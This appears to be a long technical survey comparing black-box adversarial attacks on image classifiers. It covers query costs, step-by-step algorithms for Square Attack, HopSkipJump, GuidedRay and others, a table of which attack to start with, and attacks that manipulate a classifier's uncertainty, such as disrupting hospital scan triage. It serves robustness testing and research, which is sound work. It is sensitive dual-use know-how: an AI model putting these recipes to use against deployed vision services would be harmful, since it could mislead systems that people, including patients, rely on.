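It is less surprising in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Normal noise then changes the score by a normally distributed amount. Taking the standard deviation of that amount as one unit, the average gain from a single random candidate is zero, and the average gain from the best of P candidates is:

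| P | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per step, c_P | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Ten times as many candidates therefore increase the gain of each step by only 63%.

Taking more steps is more effective. Without clipping, S steps gain S × c_P units. The accepted noise also accumulates, but its directions are mostly unrelated, so its length grows only as √S. To compare searches that end with perturbations of the same size, we have to divide the noise in each step by √S. The total gain is then approximately

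G = c_P · √S

where one unit is now the typical effect of unselected noise as large as the whole perturbation.

For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 steps, each taking the best of ten candidates, gain about 15 units. A single gradient-sign step of the same size gains about 44 if the model's weights are normally distributed, and would gain 55 if all the weights had the same size, as in the earlier example based on Goodfellow and colleagues. So even in this favourable model, a thousand candidates gain about a third as much as one gradient step.

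We can also compare two ways of spending ten times as many queries:

| Steps | Candidates per step | Candidates in total | Gain on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 37 |

The gains in the table are slightly lower than c_P · √S because they account for selected steps pointing partly in the same direction, which makes the perturbation longer. For a fixed total number of candidates, the best number per step is the one that maximizes c_P/√P. This ratio peaks at about five candidates per step and is less than half as large at 100.

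The model also helps explain the ResNet50 result. The gain from random candidates doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the gain from a gradient-sign step grows with the square root of that number. DeRidder's ImageNet images have about 179,000 values, so a gradient-sign step would gain about 337 units. A search of 100 steps would gain 15 units with ten candidates and 25 with 100, or about 5% and 7% of the gradient-sign step's gain. This difference may be too small to change many labels.

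The model leaves out several features of HEIS that matter:

- Clipping removes part of what earlier steps gained, so gains stop growing as √S.
- HEIS scores noisy copies of each candidate. If the copies have as much added noise as the candidates and N is 1, each step gains only 71% as much in the linear model. With N = 10, it gains 95%.
- Entropy has a maximum and is not linear. More candidates may help the search reach a plateau sooner without taking it any further.
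- A larger P could raise entropy without lowering accuracy.

DeRidder asks whether it would help to raise P and the candidate noise together. At small budgets, the extra queries would probably help more in a longer search with less noise per step.

### Small mutations compared with fresh samples

An attack can also use its query budget to draw a fresh perturbation each time, abandoning the current image. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with making repeated small changes, or mutations. The paper mainly studies fuzzing, which finds software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs, but it also tests four CIFAR-10 networks.

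The experiment used 600 correctly classified images for each network and a perturbation budget ε of 16/255, twice the usual size. Three of the four methods added random noise to the current perturbation at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.02ε, 0.1ε or 0.4ε. The fourth drew a new perturbation uniformly at random at each step. Each method ran for 5,000 steps and was repeated ten times.

All four methods were random walks designed to spend equal time in all parts of the permitted region, and none used the classifier's outputs to decide where to go next. A search guided toward candidates with high entropy or a low margin would spend more time in some parts than in others. Although the paper is about feedback-driven processes, this experiment doesn't test whether feedback helps.

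Xu and colleagues scored each method by

D = | share of steps with a wrong label − share under uniform sampling |

where a lower D is better. They estimated the uniform share separately, from 2,000 perturbations per image.

| Network | Wrong labels under uniform sampling | D, small | D, medium | D, large | D, fresh uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 15.9% | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.178 | 0.070 |
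| ResNet50 | 17.6% | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.232 | 0.100 |
| DenseNet169 | 17.4% | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.238 | 0.122 |
| VGG16 | 14.4% | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.191 | 0.064 |

Fresh sampling had the lowest D on every network, but the measure is biased towards it because D compares each method with uniform sampling. Even an attack that produced a wrong label at every step on WRN-28-10 would have a D of 0.841, far worse than any method in the table.

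The large mutations may even have produced more wrong labels than fresh sampling. Their D on WRN-28-10 was 0.178, and their share of wrong labels can't have been 17.8 points below the uniform rate of 15.9%. If the figures follow the stated formula, the share must have been about 34%, more than twice the uniform rate. The same reasoning applies to the other three networks, so the large mutations may have found the most adversarial images even though they rank last by D.

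The standard errors, which range from 0.093 to 0.120, are too large to settle this, since the largest gap between two methods on the same network is 0.132. The D of fresh sampling is also oddly high, because two large uniform samples on the same images should agree almost exactly. Xu and colleagues say they included uniform sampling for calibration and don't claim it is generally the best strategy for optimisation.

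The experiment is more informative about how slowly small mutations explore. Xu and colleagues used the signs of the perturbation to estimate the relaxation time, roughly the number of steps until a walk's position barely depends on where it was. The relaxation time was 45 to 56 steps for small mutations, about 10 for medium ones, 3 for large ones and 1 for fresh samples. With a relaxation time of 50, a walk of 5,000 steps may give only as much information about the average error rate as 50 independent samples, so a long walk is not equivalent to as many restarts as it has steps. For a search that does use feedback, though, staying near a good image may be what makes progress possible.

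To measure attack strength, a tester would have to count the images on which each method finds at least one wrong label within the same number of queries. The average rate of wrong labels doesn't determine that count, because it doesn't show how the errors are spread across images. At the 15.9% average rate measured on WRN-28-10, 20 fresh samples per image would fool the network on 97% of the images if every image had that same rate, but on only 15.9% if that share of the images always failed and the rest never did.

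## Choosing among other searches that need no gradient

Several other gradient-free attacks succeed on far more images than HEIS does within a fixed number of queries. They differ in how much access to the classifier they need. Most discard failed candidates, but some use them to choose where to search next.

### SimBA

SimBA, the attack that Tashiro and colleagues combined with ODS, is one of the simplest score-based searches. It has a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as single pixel values or wave patterns, and tries them in random order. For a direction q of length 1 and a step size α, the attacker queries

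x + αq

and keeps this candidate if the loss improves. Otherwise the attacker queries x − αq, and if that doesn't help either, moves on to the next direction. Each direction therefore costs one or two queries.

Because SimBA's directions are perpendicular, k accepted steps produce a perturbation of L2 length α√k. With α = 0.2, the length reaches 1 after 25 accepted steps and 5 after 625. Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise this slow growth and point out that SimBA can't undo a bad step, since no later direction overlaps with it.

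They compared SimBA with their own Square Attack on three ImageNet networks, using the same 1,000 images, an L2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| | Inception v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, failures | 35.5% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Square Attack, failures | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| SimBA, average queries | 651 | 582 | 452 |
| Square Attack, average queries | 1,100 | 616 | 377 |
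| SimBA, average on shared successes | 647 | 563 | 421 |
| Square Attack, average on shared successes | 352 | 287 | 217 |

The average query counts include only successful attacks, so they mean little without the failure rates. Square Attack looks slower on two of the networks because it also fools hard images on which SimBA fails. On the images that every attack in the test fooled, Square Attack needed about half as many queries.

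### Square Attack

Square Attack is also a hill climb guided by scores, but it uses practically the whole budget from the first query. With an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by the full ε, choosing the sign at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square with sides of h pixels.
3. For each colour channel, choose a random sign and add 2ε with that sign to every value in the square. Then clip the image to the budget and the pixel range.
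4. Query the result and keep it if its margin is lower than before.
5. Stop if the label is wrong or the queries have run out. Otherwise return to step 2, reducing h on a fixed schedule.

The step is 2ε because a value at −ε must move that far to reach +ε. Clipping removes any excess, so each value in the square ends exactly ε above or below the original unless that would put it outside the valid pixel range. Other strong L∞ attacks produce similar perturbations. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks and found that about 70% of the changes were exactly ±ε.

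The size of the square depends on p, the share of the image that it covers. For an image w pixels wide, h is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number and never less than 1. With a limit of 10,000 queries, p halves eight times. If it starts at 0.05, the value that Andriushchenko and colleagues used on ImageNet, the sides are:

| Iterations completed | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
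|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, image 224 pixels wide | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| h, image 32 pixels wide | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The early squares make large changes and the later ones refine them.

An L2 budget needs a different update, because a larger change in one region leaves less of the budget for the others. The L2 version picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other. The pattern it adds has two centres of opposite sign and fades with distance from them.

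Under an L∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet50 or VGG16, using an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries respectively. The median for VGG16 was a single query, so the initial random stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. A noise-only control for Square Attack should therefore use random stripes, since a control with ordinary pixel noise would miss this effect.

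### Why patches work better than scattered pixels

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values in a window by its weights and adds up the products. If an attacker changes some of those values by at most ε, the filter's output changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the changed pixels. This limit is highest when the attacker changes every pixel in the window.

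Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most complete windows. With 36 changed pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. Scattered pixels rarely fill a window either.

This argument concerns only the largest possible change, which occurs when each change has the same sign as its weight. Shifting every value in a patch in the same direction achieves this for a filter that averages brightness. But an edge-detecting filter often has weights that sum to zero, so it responds only at the patch's border.

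The experimental evidence is stronger. Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time on ResNet50, while holding the stripes, the budget of 0.05 and the limit of 10,000 queries fixed. Every version succeeded on all the images.

| Pixels changed in each update | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour channel | 339 | 53 |
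| Square | Independent | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square saved more queries than giving them the same sign, and doing both saved the most. Replacing the stripes with uniform random noise raised the average number of queries from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

Even the weakest version in the table far outperformed HEIS. At twice this budget and with at least 1,000 queries per image, HEIS fooled ResNet50 on only eight of 81 images. (The two tests used different images and may have used different weights.)

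*Superpixel Attack* replaces the squares with superpixels, irregular groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so the shape of each update follows the image.

### GreedyPixel

GreedyPixel takes the opposite approach and changes one pixel at a time. It first ranks the pixels by the size of their gradients on a surrogate network, then works down the list. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε over the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin on the target. The surrogate affects only the order, so an attacker without one can visit the pixels in random order.

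One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and one over a 224 × 224 image takes 401,408. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 finish well before the end of a pass, but a limit of 20,000 queries covers only 5% of the pixels in the larger image. These are the results at ε = 4/255 with that limit:

| Network | Order of pixels | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | From a surrogate | 100% | 1,997 |
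| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 2,220 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | From a surrogate | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Random | 54.9% | 14,149 |

These averages appear to include failed images, unlike those for Square Attack. The surrogate helps only a little. Allowing more queries helps much more, and with 100,000 per image the attack's success rate on ResNet50 was 98.1%.

Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but they don't compare it directly with Square Attack. They argue that an attack that changes whole blocks can produce only some of the perturbations that an attack on single pixels can. That isn't quite true of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where the squares can shrink to one pixel. The limit also matters little if the attacker runs out of queries before reaching it.

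GreedyPixel's advantage is that its changes are hard to see. In a study where 30 people looked at 50 of its CIFAR-10 examples, 47 counted as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 8 out of 50 for a rival attack with the same budget. A tester who wants subtle perturbations may consider this worth the extra queries, but it isn't an advantage if the test counts any image within the budget as a success.

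### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker with scores can also estimate the gradient and use it in an ordinary gradient attack. The direct way is to change one pixel value at a time by a small amount h in both directions:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all others. This is the finite-difference method behind ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation. Each derivative takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 301,000 for a 224 × 224 image. ZOO can update a few coordinates at a time to avoid paying for a full gradient at every step, but it still learns about only one value from each pair of queries.

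Natural evolution strategies, or NES, changes all the values at once. The attacker draws K random normal directions uₖ and computes

ĝ = (1 / 2σK) Σₖ ( L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ) ) uₖ

where σ is the size of the noise. If a direction raises the loss, it gets a positive weight, and if it lowers the loss, it gets a negative one. Ilyas and colleagues used this estimate in their score-based attack. According to Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, it reduced the number of queries by two to three orders of magnitude compared with finite differences on single pixels.

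A linear loss shows how the cost depends on the number of pixel values, n. The difference in each bracket is then 2σ(g·uₖ), where g is the true gradient, and the estimate becomes the average of (g·uₖ)uₖ. This average equals g in expectation, but each direction also adds noise in all the dimensions perpendicular to g. The expected squared error is (n + 1)/K times the squared length of g, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

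cos θ ≈ √( K / (K + n + 1) )

The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. To reach 0.5, the attacker needs K ≈ n/3, which means about 2,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 100,000 for a 224 × 224 image.

Fortunately, an attack can make progress with much worse estimates. The same linear model lets us compare NES with a search that draws random candidates and moves to the best one, as HEIS does within each step. The values are cosines for a CIFAR-10 image:

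| Queries spent on one step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Combine all pairs with NES | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

NES gets more from a large sample because it also learns from directions that make things worse.

Other attacks reduce n by estimating the gradient for tiles of pixels instead of single pixels. The Bandits attack assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes slowly between steps, so it can reuse earlier estimates. In the L∞ test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it averaged 957, 727 and 394 queries on Inception v3, ResNet50 and VGG16, which is 5 to 13 times as many as Square Attack. Estimated gradients can also fail where real gradients do, because a loss that is flat around the image gives practically the same value for every nearby query.

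### Evolutionary search and global optimisation

Evolutionary search keeps a population of perturbations instead of a single one. In each round, it queries the classifier on every member, favours those with the best scores, and combines and randomly changes them to create new members. A population can explore several regions at once, but each round takes one query per member.

Zarzecki and Arabas tested several general-purpose methods of this kind in August 2026, including a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and the Grey Wolf Optimizer. Each run used a population of 500 for up to 500 rounds, or up to about 250,000 queries. They ran each method 100 times per image, using an objective that combined cross-entropy with a penalty on the L2 length of the perturbation.

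The perturbation budget ε mattered most on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, most methods fooled the network on more than half of the images, but at 0.01 they almost always failed. Without the length penalty, differential evolution and the evolutionary algorithm each succeeded 2.6% of the time at 0.01, and the Grey Wolf Optimizer never did. For the methods that succeeded at 0.01, the paper gives the time of the first success as exactly 1, which suggests that the random starting population, or something very close to it, already contained the adversarial example.

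The paper also argues that attacking a classifier is a global optimisation problem with many local optima. As evidence, it reports that a simple local search found different perturbations from different random seeds. The search increases randomly chosen pixel values until the label changes, then shrinks the increases one by one as far as it can while keeping the label wrong. It can stop almost anywhere on the decision boundary, so different seeds would give different results even for a linear classifier. There may well be many local optima, but this result is weak evidence for them.

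The experiment was designed mainly to compare optimisers, and its results are hard to compare with those of specialised attacks, which were run on other networks with far fewer queries. The experiment's results give a tester no reason to start with a general-purpose evolutionary method.

### An attack that learns from its own queries

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, proposed an attack called RIBA in September 2026. It trains a small network during the attack to predict which perturbations will work. For each image, it repeats these steps:

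1. Draw a perturbation from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for each pixel value, and squash it to fit the budget.
2. Query the altered image, and stop if the label is wrong.
3. Store the perturbation with its result, the logit margin with its sign reversed.
4. Train the small network on the stored results to predict the margin from the perturbation.
5. Use the small network's gradient to adjust the distribution in step 1.

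RIBA therefore uses the gradients of its own small network, not those of the target. It makes 40 updates to the network and 120 to the distribution for every query, so it saves queries by doing more computation.

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack on the same networks and images, with the same L∞ budgets and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives average queries first and median queries second, for successful attacks only:

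| Network and budget | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 233 / 116 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 1,567 / 1,021 | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 1,154 / 690 | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on at least 99% of images in every test, while SimBA succeeded on only 80–85% on ImageNet. RIBA's advantage is clearest on ResNet-18, but Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that network and ran the other attacks with the settings suggested for them. On ImageNet, Square Attack had a lower average than RIBA on both networks.

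ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into blocks and doesn't rely on convolutional filters. Square Attack's median was three times as high on ViT-B/16 as on Inception v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the attack's stripes, which its designers chose for convolutional networks.

RIBA also has an entropy term, but it measures how widely the attack spreads its own perturbations, not the entropy of the predicted classes. The term keeps the search from settling too soon on one pattern. Setting its target to the usual value for this type of algorithm raised the average number of queries from 107 to 306.

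### Searching with labels alone

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted Boundary Attack from a misclassified image, which they find by drawing every pixel value at random until the label is wrong. The search then repeats two moves. It takes a random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original image, and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It keeps only moves that leave the label wrong. The search has converged when even tiny steps towards the original restore the correct label.

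Each query shows only whether one move worked, and the attack discards failed moves. On ResNet50, it averaged 1.2 million queries to converge, although the perturbation became practically invisible much earlier. Ten runs on one image ended near two different solutions at similar distances, so restarts may not change the measured distance much.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to learn from the failed moves as well. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three steps:

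1. Use binary search on the line between the current misclassified image and the original to find a point xₜ just beyond the decision boundary.
2. Query B slightly altered copies of xₜ and estimate which direction leads away from the correct label.
3. Move in that direction. If the label becomes correct, halve the step until it is wrong again.

For step 2, the attacker draws random directions u_b of length 1 and records φ_b = 1 if the copy xₜ + δu_b has a wrong label and −1 if it has the correct one. The estimated direction is

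v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

where δ is the distance from xₜ to the copies and φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. At a flat boundary, about half the copies fall on each side. The average of the directions that lead to wrong labels, minus the average of those that lead to correct ones, then points away from the correct class. The first round uses 100 copies, and B grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

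Labels are surprisingly informative at the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image and a flat boundary, 100 labels give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.14, similar to the 0.13 that NES gets from 100 scores. NES uses two queries for each direction, which offsets the extra detail in the scores. Scores are useful anywhere, but labels are informative only near the boundary, so a label-only attack has to find the boundary again after every move.

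In the tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack ran on the same images and networks. These are the median L2 lengths for untargeted attacks:

| Network and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10: Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10: HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet: Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
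| ResNet50, ImageNet: HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump's lead is largest at 5,000 queries. It also has an L∞ version, which found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same, though it was designed for L2.

The results on ResNet50 roughly show how much an attacker loses by seeing only labels. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance was 0.057, so it hadn't fooled the network on half the images at a budget of 0.05. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries at that budget. The tests used different images, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

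A tester who attacks a real service should also check δ. HopSkipJump sets it to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 3, the copies then differ from xₜ by less than a hundredth of a grey level per value. Ordinary image files can't store such small changes, so all the copies could become identical. If the service accepts only such files, δ would have to be much larger.

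### Targeted attacks with labels alone

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, look for a better way to start a targeted label-only attack than from an unaltered image of the target class. They write the altered image as

x + r·d

where d is a list of signs, +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and r is the size of every change. The attack first needs a d that leads to the target class at some r, and then has to reduce r to the budget.

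To find d, GuidedRay takes a reference image of the target class and alters it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. The signs of the differences between the result and the original form a candidate direction. The attack tests each candidate with a single query, setting r to the root-mean-square difference between the two images. If the classifier returns the target class, a binary search finds the smallest r that works. The attack then flips the signs in blocks, starting with the whole image and moving to smaller and smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that reduces r. This last stage comes from RayS, an earlier untargeted attack.

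Reference images help because most sign patterns never lead to a chosen class. On ImageNet, patterns derived from images of the target class reached it 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for patterns from other images. Variety among the candidates also helps. On CIFAR-10, sets of 200 very similar candidates contained a working direction in 73% of trials, while more varied sets did in 98%.

Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay and HopSkipJump the same networks, budgets and reference image. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded within each query limit:

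| Dataset, budget and attack | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03: HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03: GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.2: HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.2: GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4% when it had 30 reference images instead of one. But the perturbation budget of 0.2 is large, so these ImageNet results don't show how well the attack would do with small changes. GuidedRay also beat RayS by a wide margin, though RayS had no reference image in that comparison.

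### Where entropy could replace the usual loss

SimBA, Square Attack and GreedyPixel only compare loss values. To use entropy instead, an attacker would replace the loss with H, keep candidates that raise H, and stop when the predicted label changes.

NES and RIBA use the size of the differences as well as their order, so the choice of criterion could matter more, and there is some evidence of this for RIBA. When Krone and colleagues replaced the margin between log probabilities with the margin between the probabilities themselves, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579. Both margins have the same sign, but the probability margin barely changes while the classifier is nearly certain, so the small network has little to learn from. Entropy is also almost flat there, so it would probably have the same problem. The probability margin did best in Xie and colleagues' PGD tests, but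 PGD's sign step avoids this problem and would protect NES in a similar way.

Entropy has no obvious role in the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or GuidedRay, which need to know only whether a label counts as a success.

No comparison described here tests entropy and the margin in the same search. Comparing HEIS with Square Attack wouldn't isolate the effect of the criterion, because the two attacks also differ in their noise, starting image and stopping rule. A cleaner test would run Square Attack once with each criterion, using the same images, random seeds and query limit, and checking the label at every query. It should leave out images that the classifier already mislabels once the initial stripes are added, since the criterion plays no part in those successes.

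### Which attack to run

Four groups of attacks have query counts from shared tests: SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits; RIBA and Square Attack; HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack; and GuidedRay and HopSkipJump. Comparisons across these tests are only rough. GreedyPixel's results are especially hard to compare with the others because its perturbation budget of 4/255 is half the usual one for CIFAR-10.

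The query limit may depend on the service as well as on the price. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. A service could also block an attacker for sending a long run of nearly identical images.

For most tests with scores, Square Attack is the best first choice, because it is simple, rarely fails on undefended networks and has only one setting to choose. The table suggests where to start in other cases too:

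| Access | Norm and goal | Queries per image | Start with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | L∞, untargeted | Up to 10,000 | Square Attack | No failures on ResNet50 at ε = 0.05, 73 queries on average |
| Scores | L∞, untargeted, vision transformer | Up to 10,000 | Square Attack and RIBA | Medians of 102 and 79 queries at ε = 0.05 |
| Scores | L2, untargeted | Up to 10,000 | Square Attack, L2 version | 0.7% failures on ResNet50 at a length of 5 |
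| Scores | L∞, changes hard to see | 20,000 or more | GreedyPixel | 100% success on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ResNet50 at ε = 4/255 |
| Labels | L2 or L∞, untargeted | 1,000 to 25,000 | HopSkipJump | Median L2 length of 0.84 on ResNet50 after 20,000 queries |
| Labels and an image of the target class | L∞, targeted | 500 to 5,000 | GuidedRay | 81% success on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 within 5,000 queries |

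## Attacks that aim at the classifier's stated uncertainty

The attacks compared so far all succeed when the classifier gives a wrong label, and HEIS raises entropy only to cause this. Other attackers try to change the entropy itself, whether or not the label changes. They threaten any system that uses the classifier's uncertainty to decide what to do with an image.

### Who depends on the entropy

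A hospital might let software handle the scans that a classifier is sure about and send the rest to a doctor. An attacker can disrupt this by raising or lowering the classifier's uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call the first an under-confidence attack and the second an over-confidence attack.

Suppose a hospital's doctors review every scan with an entropy above 0.5, normally 50 out of 1,000 a day. An under-confidence attack that pushes another 400 scans over the threshold gives them nine times as many scans to review, and patients wait longer. If every label is still correct, a test of robust accuracy would not detect the problem.

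An over-confidence attack can harm patients when a classifier sends only uncertain scans to a doctor. If the classifier is wrong about a scan and the attack lowers the prediction's entropy from 0.9 to 0.2, no doctor sees the mistake. The same attack can get an image past a filter meant to reject anything unlike the training data.

Some of these attacks require the attacker to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked classifiers that may decline to answer. Their attack lowers the classifier's confidence when it is right and raises it when it is wrong, without changing the predicted label, so that users don't notice. Ledda et al. (2023) proposed a simpler version that shifts the classifier's uncertainty in the same direction for every image and needs no true labels.

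### Two losses for two directions

For an over-confidence attack, Ledda and colleagues minimise

−ln p_ŷ

where ŷ is the label that the classifier gave the original image. This is the ordinary cross-entropy attack run backwards. The predicted class already has the highest probability, so raising it further is usually the easiest way to lower entropy. If the prediction was wrong, the attack makes the classifier more certain of its mistake.

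For an under-confidence attack, they minimise the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform target:

−(1/C) Σₖ ln pₖ

This loss is lowest when all C classes are equally probable, which is also where entropy is highest. Elsewhere, the two measures can rank outputs differently. With three classes, the output (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) has an entropy of 0.70 and a loss of 2.77, while (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.64 and a loss of 1.61. Minimising the loss therefore favours the second output, even though its entropy is lower. The loss heavily penalises any class probability near zero, even when the other classes are about equally probable.

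In return, the loss keeps a large gradient on near-certain predictions, where entropy's gradient is very small. Its derivative with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/C. If a ten-class network gives one class 99.9% and divides the rest equally, the derivative for the leading logit has magnitude 0.90, compared with 0.009 for entropy. This makes little difference to PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient, but it could help NES a lot.

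Neither loss forces the label to stay the same, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to add that as a constraint. In principle, this barely lowers the entropy the attacker can reach, because the correct class can remain the most probable by a small margin while entropy is nearly at its maximum.

### Calibration attacks

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attack*, set out to destroy this match. Ledda and colleagues describe their four attacks:

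- under-confidence, which lowers confidence on every image;
- over-confidence, which raises it on every image;
- maximum miscalibration, which lowers it on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones;
- random confidence, which gives each image its own random target. It does less damage but leaves a more natural-looking spread of confidence values.

The four have different goals, none of which requires a gradient. A score-based search could pursue each goal by ranking candidates on the probability of the predicted class.

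Ledda and colleagues argue that testers don't need a separate robustness measure for every goal of this kind. It is enough to find the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can reach for each image. They call the difference the uncertainty span:

span = H(x + δ↑) − H(x + δ↓)

Here δ↑ is the perturbation from the under-confidence attack and δ↓ is the perturbation from the over-confidence attack. A real attack finds only some of the possible values, so the measured span is a lower bound on the true span.

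### Does adversarial training help?

Ledda and colleagues expect adversarial training to protect against both kinds of attack, and they begin with a two-class argument. Let r be the true probability that an image belongs to the first class. Ordinary training, with enough data, leads the network to predict r. Now suppose that an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β in either direction. If the network predicts q, its average loss under attack is

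−r ln(q − β) − (1 − r) ln(1 − q − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = r − β(2r − 1)

This is closer to one half than r is. With r = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network predicts 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training should therefore make a network less confident even on clean images.

With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network that keeps images away from the boundary also limits how far an attacker can raise their entropy. The argument about over-confidence attacks is weaker. Ledda and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts from a higher entropy must lower it further to reach a given value, but the higher start also makes a larger drop possible. They acknowledge that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

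They then tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, on 8,000 images from each dataset. Each attack ran PGD for 150 steps, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are five of the CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence, before the attack | Mean uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 64.2% | −1 point | 0.149 (unreliable) |
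| ResNet-18 | 52.5% | 39 points | 0.335 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 27 points | 0.368 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.3% | 9 points | 0.821 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.9% | 15 points | 0.920 |

Excluding the neural ODE, the spans on CIFAR-10 ranged from 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy. On ImageNet they ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, or 20% to 33% of the maximum. An attacker can therefore still change the entropy of these models substantially. The test included no undefended model, so it is hard to say how much of the protection comes from adversarial training.

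Robust accuracy predicts the span poorly. Across the 14 remaining CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.44, and the WideResNet in the table has the largest span despite a respectable robust accuracy.

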